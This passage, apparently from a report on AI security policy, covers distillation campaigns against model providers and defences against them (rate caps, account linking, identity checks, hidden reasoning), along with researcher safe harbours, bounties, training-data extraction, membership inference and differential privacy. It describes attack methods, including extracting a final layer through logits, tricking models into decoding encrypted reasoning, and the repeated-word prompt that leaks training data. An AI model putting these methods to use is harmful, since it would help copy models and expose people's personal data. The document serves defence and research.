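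Two customers on OpenAI's forum guessed at other reasons, one that the company wanted to save money and the other that it was short of computing power, but neither had evidence. Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant whom Sawers quotes, thinks fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow for both sellers and buyers compared with the alternatives. His view fits OpenAI's account fairly well.

### What other providers offer

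Google still sells fine-tuning of its own closed models. In June 2026, the models customers could fine-tune included Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the Gemini 2.5 series, according to StreamingMeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro* (2026).

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, publishes a list of the models that customers may fine-tune on its Bedrock service. Most are Amazon's own Nova and Titan models, but in July 2026 the list also included Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model from Anthropic. A listed model may soon be retired. Nova Canvas was still on the list that month, although AWS had already set its end of life for 30 September.

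Microsoft announced in February 2026 that it would let existing customers keep fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and that new customers could qualify as existing customers until 31 March. It planned to run fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o until 31 March 2027, about eleven weeks longer than OpenAI's own customers would have them.

Amazon also fine-tunes open-weight models for its customers, including Qwen models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026) describes an interface compatible with OpenAI's, so a customer who leaves OpenAI may not have to rewrite much code.

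### What customers and researchers lose

A customer who has paid to fine-tune a model loses it when the base model shuts down, and can't make a new one on OpenAI's later models. This will matter little to many customers, since a better model with a good prompt may be enough. But in a forum thread titled *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, one customer who creates fictional characters writes that prompts and document retrieval can't keep a personality consistent. In another thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer complains that the remaining products don't allow machine-learning experiments. These few complaints come from people with a reason to complain, so they don't show how common the problem is.

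Egler and colleagues made all 13 of their test models through OpenAI's service. After January, outside researchers won't be able to repeat the work there with newer models unless OpenAI makes an exception. Without one, they would know less about how well a leading model's safeguards survive fine-tuning, although OpenAI and anyone with special access could still find out.

Critics can also argue that such closures push customers towards open-weight models, where the provider's checks no longer apply. That route is easy to take. Help Net Security's *Crusoe brings serverless fine-tuning to AI model development* (2026) describes a service that fine-tunes an open model and gives the customer the weights, which can be run anywhere. The article also reports that more teams are choosing this route, but it gives no figures and reads like the company's own announcement.

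## Setting limits on testing by ordinary account holders

A customer who can't fine-tune a model can still learn a lot about it by asking enough questions. A provider therefore has to decide how many questions ordinary account holders may send and what they may ask. These limits affect competitors and criminals, but also researchers looking for faults that the provider would want to know about.

### What someone can learn by asking

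The most valuable thing to learn about a model is how it solves problems, because a competitor can use distillation to train its own model to do the same. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that this text can contain information missing from the final answer. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that in an internal OpenAI study, models trained on another model's exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than models trained on summaries of it.

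A copy made by training a model on another model's answers, known as distillation, doesn't inherit the original's safeguards. Blocking dangerous questions doesn't keep the copy from gaining dangerous abilities, because general reasoning skill carries over to other subjects. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes research in which distillation moved a model closer to dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied answers contained little about those subjects.

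Account holders can also use queries to find where a model's refusals fail. Anthropic caught one AI lab sending more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for getting Claude to reveal its reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, but the lab used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Another lab, Zhipu, gave up on Anthropic's Fable model and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and a rival company's model because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards.

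Someone can even work out some of a model's weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. This layer turns an internal list of numbers, about 2,000 long in one of those models, into a score for every token the model could write next. The scores for tens of thousands of possible tokens therefore all depend on those 2,000 numbers. Once the researchers had collected slightly more than 2,000 sets of scores, each new set was a combination of earlier ones. They worked out the length of the internal list from the point at which this happened, and used the scores to calculate the layer, apart from a mathematical transformation they couldn't determine.

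The attack was cheap because some APIs both returned the probabilities of the most likely next tokens and let customers raise or lower a chosen token's score. OpenAI gave permission for the experiments. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers measured only the length of the list and estimated that extracting the layer would cost $2,000 to $8,000, depending on the version. They warned every provider they knew to be vulnerable, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder or more expensive.

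Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method beyond one layer and no immediate practical use for the layer they recovered. Distillation remains a larger concern for providers.

### The campaigns that developers have disclosed

OpenAI has suspected DeepSeek since late 2024, when Microsoft's security team noticed unusual activity from accounts possibly linked to the company. Microsoft and OpenAI blocked the accounts, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI say they blocked suspicious accounts possibly linked to Deepseek*. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000.

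The numbers then grew quickly. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that in June, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges to operators affiliated with Alibaba. By September, Anthropic had counted over 151 million for Alibaba between May and July alone. OpenAI says it now acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

Outsiders can't check most of this. The counts come from the companies' own logs. The companies have commercial reasons to accuse their rivals, and Anthropic also uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) points out that OpenAI published no technical evidence when it blamed people working for Moonshot for the core of a campaign in July 2026. That month, Moonshot had denied making its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

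Three US agencies support the companies' general account. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six Chinese companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. For a provider setting limits, who was responsible matters less than how they spread their requests:

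| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | 3,500 | Under 860 |
| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in spring 2026 | 400,000 | 1,500 | 13 |
| OpenAI's July case, two busiest days | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 |

The averages for the longer campaigns understate how heavily attackers used each account, because providers close accounts and attackers then replace them. Even so, a busy programmer could send more requests in a day than most of these accounts did.

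### Why a cap depends on linking accounts

A *rate cap* limits how many queries an account may send in a given time. Suppose a provider allows each account 1,000 queries a day and an attacker wants 10 million answers. Collecting them would take 10,000 days (about 27 years) with one account, but ten days with a thousand accounts.

The provider can try to work out which accounts belong together and make them share one cap. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 accounts, each capped at 1,000 queries a day. If the provider links 900 of them, the attacker still has 100 separate caps plus one shared cap, which allows 101,000 queries a day.

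| Attacker's accounts | Share linked by the provider | Time to collect 10 million answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 27 years |
| 1,000 | None | 10 days |
| 1,000 | 90% | 99 days |
| 1,000 | 99% | 2.5 years |
| 10,000 | 90% | 10 days |

The last row shows why linking most accounts isn't enough if new ones are easy to open. Lowering the cap has the same weakness, and it also hurts honest users. If the cap drops from 1,000 queries a day to 100, an attacker can make up for it by opening ten times as many accounts, but a researcher who wants to ask 2,000 questions ten times each needs 200 days instead of 20.

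An attacker may also need far fewer than 10 million answers. In five months, a single account collecting 1,000 a day could gather as many exchanges as Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. Anthropic's research found that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. Caps therefore work best against large campaigns and offer very little protection against a patient attacker who knows what to ask.

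Providers link accounts by looking for features that separate customers are unlikely to share. Anthropic found accounts with identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. The US agencies' warning signs include uninterrupted use around the clock and new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

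Attackers hide these links by buying access through proxy services, which resell it from large pools of accounts. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic says it tries to trace the organisation behind a pool instead of banning accounts one by one. But when Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

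Carlini and colleagues warn that linking accounts also creates significant privacy risks, because a provider can stop people from splitting their queries across accounts only by pooling everyone's queries. The more history the provider keeps for this purpose, the more a leak could expose.

### Identity checks

An identity check makes each new account harder to open. Anthropic's systems can require one when they detect signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and the company bans accounts that fail. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most customers the process, but an attacker can collect answers before being checked.

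Attackers get around the checks with false identities or with API keys stolen from real customers. Anthropic says MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company that had no obvious link to MiniMax. Even a provider that knows who its customer is may not know where the answers go. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from people using Claude through intermediaries, so no check on those users would have revealed the eventual buyer.

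### Giving away less in each answer

A provider can also make each answer less useful for copying the model. It can stop returning token probabilities, or forbid requests that both ask for probabilities and adjust scores. Carlini and colleagues found that their attack cost about ten times as much without this combination, but still worked with no probabilities at all as long as customers could adjust scores. Removing score adjustment would hinder legitimate uses, such as keeping a model's output within a fixed set of words.

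Hiding the model's reasoning protects more valuable information, but providers needed several attempts to do it well. OpenAI encrypts the reasoning and hands the encrypted block to the customer's software, which sends it back with the next request. In the July campaign, attackers copied blocks into other conversations and asked the model, which could read them, to write out their contents. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* stresses that the attackers didn't break the encryption. OpenAI has since fixed the bug that allowed this.

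In OpenAI's automated tests, attacks on reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. An attacker who wants 10,000 pieces of reasoning needs fewer than 20,000 attempts at the 54% rate and about 5 million at the 0.2% rate. Caps and account linking are much more likely to stop someone who needs 5 million attempts. These rates are averages, so an attacker who finds an unusually good technique will need fewer attempts.

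More troublingly, the US agencies advise providers to alter answers subtly for suspected distillers, and say providers can also move them to a weaker model without telling them. This could waste a competitor's time and money. But if the provider wrongly suspects a safety researcher, the researcher may publish test results for a model that no ordinary customer uses. A banned researcher would at least know that something had gone wrong. Providers that secretly degrade answers should exempt known research accounts and warn researchers in their terms that this can happen.

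### Terms that forbid probing

Terms of service are the easiest limit to introduce. They can forbid customers from training competing models or trying to bypass safeguards, and they let the provider close an account or sue if customers break them. They may matter more for distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, than for most kinds of copying, because copyright offers little protection against it. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that distillation isn't "model theft" because it can't copy software code, the part of a model that copyright could plausibly protect.

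A contract does little to deter someone with a false name and a stolen credit card. It has more effect on people who signed up honestly and have something to lose, including most academic researchers.

### The effect on good-faith research

In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies' terms and bans were deterring research the public needed. (*Red teaming* means attacking a system to find its faults.) They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most details to protect the people involved, but described one case. An artist found that Midjourney's image generator had what he called a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Midjourney also blocked his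 credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open new accounts, and the lost subscriptions cost him hundreds of dollars.

Longpre and colleagues also describe less visible effects. Some researchers chose milder subjects than the ones they thought important, or showed their findings only to close contacts. Much of the research focused on Meta's Llama models, partly because researchers can run a downloaded copy without risking suspension.

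This evidence shows that the problem existed but not how common it was. It comes mainly from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues, and the artist is himself one of the authors. The paper acknowledges that its sample leaves out people who gave up on such research, so it could understate the deterrent effect. It also says that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, so some researchers may have feared bans that were unlikely.

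US law added to the uncertainty. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorisation or exceeds the access they were given. A developer could argue that a jailbreak does this, although how the law applies to attacks on AI models is complicated. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get around technical protections on copyrighted works. Some violations of either law are crimes.

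The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Its definition covers testing for security flaws, so someone who gets a chatbot to produce racist text in order to measure bias can't be sure of being covered. The policy also doesn't prevent private lawsuits. Longpre and colleagues mention no developer that had sued a safety researcher, but they note that OpenAI, in seeking to dismiss a copyright suit by the *New York Times*, alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

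An open letter published with the paper asked AI companies to protect independent evaluation, and more than 100 researchers, lawyers and others signed it.

### Safe harbours and researcher accounts

The paper proposes that companies make two promises. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company agrees not to sue people who test its system in good faith and follow published rules, such as reporting flaws promptly and leaving other people's data alone. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it makes reasonable efforts not to suspend these testers' accounts and restores any it suspends by mistake. Researchers need both, because a promise not to sue is little use to someone who can no longer log in. Neither protects them from criminal prosecution, which only governments can rule out.

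Longpre and colleagues consider it most important that the company isn't the only judge of good faith. Otherwise it could withdraw the protection from anyone who embarrassed it.

Attackers may claim to be researchers. The paper responds that protection depends on what people do, so someone who sells a flaw instead of reporting it loses the protection. This is a strong answer for the legal promise, since a court can review everything the person did. It works less well for the technical promise, because by the time a provider learns that a supposed researcher isn't going to report anything, that person already has the system's answers.

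For this reason the paper suggests reviewing some researchers in advance. A university or non-profit organisation could approve them, give them access through its own API keys and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta has used a similar arrangement for research on its social media data, with the University of Michigan as intermediary. A company unwilling to share the decision about who gets access could instead run an appeals process with published criteria. Appeals matter a good deal at the scale of OpenAI's enforcement, because if a provider acts against 10,000 accounts in a week and is wrong about 1% of them, 100 innocent customers lose access.

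Vetting can be cheated. In February 2026, Anthropic listed security research programmes, educational accounts and start-up programmes among the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. It has since tightened its checks on all three, which will also make it harder for real researchers without a well-known employer to be accepted.

### Bounties and reporting channels

A *bug bounty* pays outsiders who find a flaw and report it privately. OpenAI has the most clearly documented offers in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* reports that the company's security bounty rewarded 409 flaws between April 2023 and March 2026. In November, rewards for findings of medium or higher severity then more than quadrupled on average, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*.

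In March OpenAI added a separate safety bounty for problems that aren't security flaws in the usual sense. For example, it covers text that takes over an AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* notes that testers must use their own test accounts as the victims. Ordinary jailbreaks don't qualify, although Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) says OpenAI runs occasional private campaigns on particular harms. Other companies' contests partly fill this gap. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, describes one that offers $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models.

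| Offer | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty, 2026 | Security flaws, for up to $172,000 with bonuses | Harmful behaviour that isn't a security flaw |
| OpenAI safety bounty, 2026 | Hijacked agents, leaked reasoning, ways around bans | Ordinary jailbreaks |
| OpenAI private campaigns, 2026 | Chosen harms, such as help with biological weapons | Researchers whom OpenAI hasn't accepted |
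| Gray Swan contest, 2026 | Jailbreaks of leading companies' models | Testing outside the contest |
| OpenAI safe harbour, 2024 | Security research and academic research on model safety | Work outside an unclear boundary |
| Anthropic and Meta safe harbours, 2024 | Traditional security research | Anyone the company decides didn't act in good faith |

OpenAI widened its safe harbour after reading a draft of the paper by Longpre and colleagues. The last two rows describe policies as of March 2024, so a researcher should read the current version before relying on either. A bounty pays for certain findings but isn't a safe harbour, so a tester who spends weeks on jailbreaks and finds nothing eligible may have broken the terms without gaining any protection.

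Reporting a vulnerability privately to AI providers can bring quick results. In early July 2026, researchers found that a company's weaker model would write out the encrypted reasoning of its stronger model. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. After the providers acknowledged the report, the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

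### Telling a researcher from an attacker

Those researchers were testing OpenAI's defences in the same month as the distillation campaign, with closely related methods. Unlike the people running the campaign, the researchers reported what they found, but a provider can't tell who will do that while the requests are arriving.

Volume and focus are better early signs. In a distillation campaign, hundreds of coordinated accounts send thousands of variations of the same prompt, all aimed at one valuable ability. A safety researcher more often uses one account under a real name and asks about many kinds of harm. But a researcher's test script may also run all night and repeat a template thousands of times, matching two of the warning signs. OpenAI's safety bounty also explicitly covers finding ways around bans, and a researcher doing that has to behave like someone evading a ban.

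Even a useful report doesn't prove that the sender acted in good faith. Anthropic describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they had broken into.

A provider can avoid some of this guesswork by letting researchers register before testing. The researcher names the account, the kind of test, the dates and the expected number of queries. The provider then raises the cap, turns off automatic bans and secret changes to answers for that account, and contacts the researcher if the traffic doesn't match the plan. A total query allowance limits the damage if the provider trusts the wrong person. With 50,000 queries per registration, an attacker would need 200 false registrations to collect 10 million answers. Three would be enough to match the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek, so registered accounts still shouldn't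 see hidden reasoning unless the study requires it.

Registration doesn't help people who find a fault by accident or want to stay anonymous, so the provider also needs to offer a reporting address that anyone can use and promise not to punish people for reporting.

The firm with the customer-service assistant can use a simpler arrangement. It has some reason to worry about copying. In The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google's John Hultquist warns that smaller companies that train models on sensitive business data face the same risk. Few customers need to send more than 50 messages a day about a refund, so a low cap would inconvenience few people. The firm can publish an address for reports and a short safe harbour, and give a larger allowance to any researcher who submits a reasonable plan.

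## Protecting personal data in training sets, logs and test records

The customer-service firm can control who reads its stored conversations, but a model trained on them may repeat parts of them to anyone with an account. Logs and test records also contain personal data, and the firm can easily overlook them when it sets permissions. Logs hold whatever customers typed, including home addresses and health complaints. Test records hold the customer questions that engineers use to compare prompts. They may also describe attacks that got past the filters, which someone who stole the records could use to obtain more personal data.

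### Getting training data out of a model

*Training-data extraction* means getting a model to reproduce passages from its training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of word-for-word passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, just by querying it. Some of these passages appeared in only one training document.

Chatbots can also reveal personal data from their training sets, although they at first seemed safer. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) got almost nothing from ChatGPT with the older method. They then asked it to repeat a single word, such as "poem", forever. After a few hundred repetitions, it sometimes began copying its training data, including one person's email signature with contact details. They collected more than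 10,000 different passages for $200. Of the outputs they checked for personal data, 16.9% contained real details that the model had memorised.

The trick worked only on that model, but the study also has a lesson for people testing other models. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the beginnings of 1,000 passages it had already revealed, it completed just 3.5% of them exactly. If a firm types in the start of a customer record and the model doesn't complete it, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model hasn't memorized the record.

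*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks that undo a chatbot's training and recover thousands of passages of its training data. Fine-tuning can do this too. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes how a colleague fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and got it to produce pieces of *New York Times* articles. A customer with permission to fine-tune a model may therefore also be able to read its earlier training data.

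In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) extracted 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from a jailbroken Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% without a jailbreak, while GPT-4.1 stopped at 4%. However, most of their attempts on eleven copyrighted books produced 10% or less, and they mainly chose books that another model was known to have memorised. These figures are a poor guide to the risk for private records, because many copies of a famous novel circulate online, whereas a customer's complaint may appear only once.

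The evidence that language models memorize personal details is weaker than it first looks. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models of up to 13 billion parameters in 32 languages. Given the text just before each item, the largest model completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. In most of these cases, the prompt almost contained the answer. For example, it might include a fax number that differed from the phone number by a digit or two. When the researchers excluded such hints, the success rate fell to nearly zero.

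This is a good reason to distrust earlier studies of the same kind, but not to assume that large commercial models are safe. Luo and colleagues' models are small by current standards, and the repeated-word trick revealed people's details even though the prompt contained no hint about whose they were.

A firm can avoid mistaking good guesses for leaks by testing its model on text the model cannot have seen, such as conversations that arrived after its last retraining. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) did this in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, using an open model, OLMo 2 32B, and passages from Wikipedia. The model reproduced ten-token endings of unseen passages about 24% as often as those of passages from its training data, so roughly a quarter of the apparent leaks at that length were just predictable text. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens,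 or about 37 words, but an address is much shorter, so the comparison with unseen text matters even more for personal data.

### Finding out whether a record was used

*Membership inference* means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. A record's presence can be sensitive even if the attacker doesn't recover its contents. For example, if a clinic trained a model on the notes of its HIV patients, anyone who learns that a person's notes were included also learns their diagnosis.

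Membership inference works because a model usually assigns slightly higher probability to text from its training data than to similar text it wasn't trained on. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 comparison models to measure this difference. Under typical training conditions, their attack still scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In one experiment, the score rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when they halved the dataset and trained on it twice. They found no correlation between success at membership inference and success at extraction, so a firm that tests for only one may miss the other.

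In the cleanest experiment, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (October 2026), Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues repeated a late stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B. They took 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one from each pair, chosen by coin flip. They then compared their model with the original, whose training was otherwise the same. No real attacker has such a good comparison. Even so, a test that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents identified only 3.8% of those the model had seen once. Refining the score and setting a separate threshold for each type of document raised this to 31.4%.

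It is much easier to detect that a model trained on a document if the model saw it repeatedly, or if several documents are tested together. The researchers could identify most papers that the model had seen between four and eight times. With 13 matched pairs, they had an 80% chance of showing that the model had trained on a collection, even when they couldn't be sure about any single document.

A person who appears once in a huge web dataset is therefore fairly well hidden, but someone who has written to the firm forty times is not. Fine-tuning adds to the risk because it uses much less data and often goes through it several times, as *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out. Removing duplicates and training for fewer rounds are simple precautions. Using a small model does not reliably reduce the risk. *Unintended Memorization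 of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models revealed more personal data before any fine-tuning, but that fine-tuning increased the amount more consistently in models with fewer than 4 billion parameters.

### Collecting less and removing identifiers

Nobody can extract a record that the firm never collected. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires *data minimisation*, which means an organisation may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. California's privacy law has a similar test of what is necessary and proportionate. The firm can stop asking for a date of birth if an order number is enough, block card numbers before they reach storage, and retrain only on conversations that could improve the assistant.

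Next, the firm should remove the identifiers it doesn't need. *Pseudonymisation* replaces a name with a code and stores the list linking the two separately. The firm needs such codes to limit how many conversations one customer contributes to a training run, and to find a customer's data when they ask the firm to delete it. Under the GDPR, pseudonymised data is still personal data for anyone who holds the list. The model can be trained without the codes, so the training copy can use invented names and addresses instead.

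Automatic tools miss some identifiers. If 50,000 conversations contain two identifiers each and a tool finds 99% of them, 1,000 remain. Free text can also identify people without naming them, as when a customer mentions being the only dentist on a small island. For prompt tests, a better solution is to invent questions that cover the same problems.

Data protection law may also apply to the finished model. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, gave the opinion that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of someone extracting that data, or getting it through ordinary queries, is insignificant. A firm that wants to treat its weights as anonymous therefore needs extraction tests to support the claim.

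### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one record can affect the result of a calculation, such as the training of a model. A training method M satisfies it if, for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Pr means probability, which is needed because the training method includes random noise. S could be all the models that complete "Maria's address is" correctly. The number e is about 2.718. ε (epsilon) sets how much more likely one record can make any result, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. Since D and D′ can swap places, the rule also limits how much less likely a record can make a result.

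Suppose ε = 1 and δ = 0, and an observer thinks it equally likely that Maria's record was or wasn't used, so the odds are 1 to 1. Training is at most 2.718 times as likely to produce any given model with her record as without it, so seeing the model can raise the odds to at most 2.718 to 1, a probability of about 73% (2.718 ÷ 3.718). An observer who starts at 1% can reach only about 2.7%. These limits hold for any attack and whatever else the observer knows, as long as the starting odds already reflect that knowledge.

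To train a model this way, engineers calculate how each example would change the weights, cap the size of that change, and add random noise to the total. The noise hides individual records but makes the model worse. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) measured how much worse a small Llama model performed on two standard tasks. The confidence limits in the table assume even starting odds and ignore δ.

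| ε | Observer's highest possible confidence | Sorting news by topic | Judging whether one sentence follows from another |
|---|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 100% | 90.1% | 79.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 77.1% | 48.3% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 76.0% | 47.2% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 75.3% | 46.2% |

Random guessing would get about a third of the answers right on the last task, so the model has lost most of its skill there. Nearly all the loss comes with the step to ε = 8, a setting that formally guarantees almost no privacy. But the guarantee covers the worst case, and real attacks usually fall well short of that, so a weak setting may still protect people in practice.

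Models trained with differential privacy also make more things up. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles about recent AI products and checked the claims in the articles it then wrote. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of supported claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. With private fine-tuning at ε = 8, the share was 31.6%, so the training produced no measurable gain in accuracy. Privately trained models learned a fact only if it appeared several times in the training data.

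Google has gone furthest with VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports ε of at most 2 and no memorised text in a test on about a million training samples. The model answered 11% of the questions in a general-knowledge test, against 40% for the similar-sized Gemma 3, although Gemma 3 also benefits from newer training methods. Google compares VaultGemma's performance with that of models trained without differential privacy about five years earlier.

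The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person. If someone's text fills three sequences, ε for that person can be as high as 6, and an observer starting at even odds could in principle reach 99.8% confidence. A buyer therefore needs to know both ε and what counts as a record. NIST has published a guide to judging such claims, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

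If the customer-service firm has already removed duplicates and identifiers, differential privacy is probably not worth the loss of accuracy. A hospital training a simple classifier on patient notes might reasonably accept that loss.

### Encryption and readers

RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends encrypting data in storage, in transit and during use. As with the weights, encryption doesn't stop anyone who is allowed to use the key. The firm should therefore use separate keys for training data, logs and test records, so that access to one doesn't give access to the others.

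The developer should also reconsider who can read the raw conversations. Its table of access rights lets model engineers and technical reviewers read the training data, but they can do most of their work on the copy with invented names. The developer can require temporary permission and a second person's approval to read the originals. Descriptions of unfixed weaknesses belong in a separate file that only the people fixing those weaknesses can open. An outside evaluator may also have reasons to keep its tests from the developer.

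### How long to keep the logs

The longer the firm keeps a conversation, the more time someone has to steal it, but deleting it destroys any evidence of misuse it contains. That evidence may be spread over several conversations. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze of OpenAI gives the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or which security tools can detect it. Either question on its own could come from an honest administrator.

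According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the company keeps API usage logs for up to 30 days by default, and approved customers can have their content excluded from them.

| Arrangement | Misuse it can reveal | Main cost or risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full logging with no deletion date | Slow campaigns, and old cases when new evidence appears | A thief or a court can obtain years of conversations | Test sets in OpenAI's evaluation service, kept until the customer deletes them |
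| Short retention | Patterns within the period | Recent conversations remain exposed | OpenAI's API by default |
| Automatic review, with people reading only what it flags | The same patterns, except those the software misses | Software reads everything, and people read some innocent conversations | Anthropic's most capable models |
| Zero retention for approved customers | Whatever a single request gives away | The provider can't investigate later | OpenAI's API, by approval |

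Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from its strongest models for 30 days, even for most business customers who previously had zero retention, because it decided that zero retention was too risky for these models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some jailbreaks consist of hundreds of slight variations on one prompt, which look suspicious only when seen together. By default, no employee can read the conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for example after an automatic flag, and they cannot alter the record of their access. The system deletes the data after 30 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

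This seems the best of the four for most providers, as long as the flags are reasonably accurate. If software wrongly flags 0.1% of 10 million conversations, reviewers will have grounds to read 10,000 innocent ones.

Thirty days is also shorter than some of the campaigns providers want to catch. The campaign Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in June ran for 45 days, so a 30-day log could not have held all of it. A provider can reduce this problem by deleting the text of conversations but keeping the account, time and type of flag for longer. These records are still personal data if they can be linked to a person, but they reveal much less than the text.

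Many banks and hospitals cannot accept even 30 days, and both companies have started to offer them another option. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system that looks for patterns across conversations while the text stays on the customer's own servers or under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of a problem. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system that sends flags to the customer's own reviewers.

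Both designs should work well against a dishonest employee or someone using a stolen login, since the customer also wants to catch them. They are weaker if the customer is misusing the model, because an alert then warns the attacker, and the provider can't read the conversations to check the customer's denial. OpenAI can still act on the signal alone, and it reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer to investigate a severe risk. Neither announcement gives a figure for how many more attacks these systems catch than checks on single requests, so it is hard to judge how much zero retention reduces safety.

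The rules also have exceptions that a customer could miss. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with zero retention for their own internal applications until the new system is ready. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child abuse, whatever the customer has agreed. Its zero-retention terms also don't cover files uploaded for fine-tuning or evaluation, which stay until the customer deletes them, so a hospital with zero retention for its chats could still have years of test questions on OpenAI's servers.

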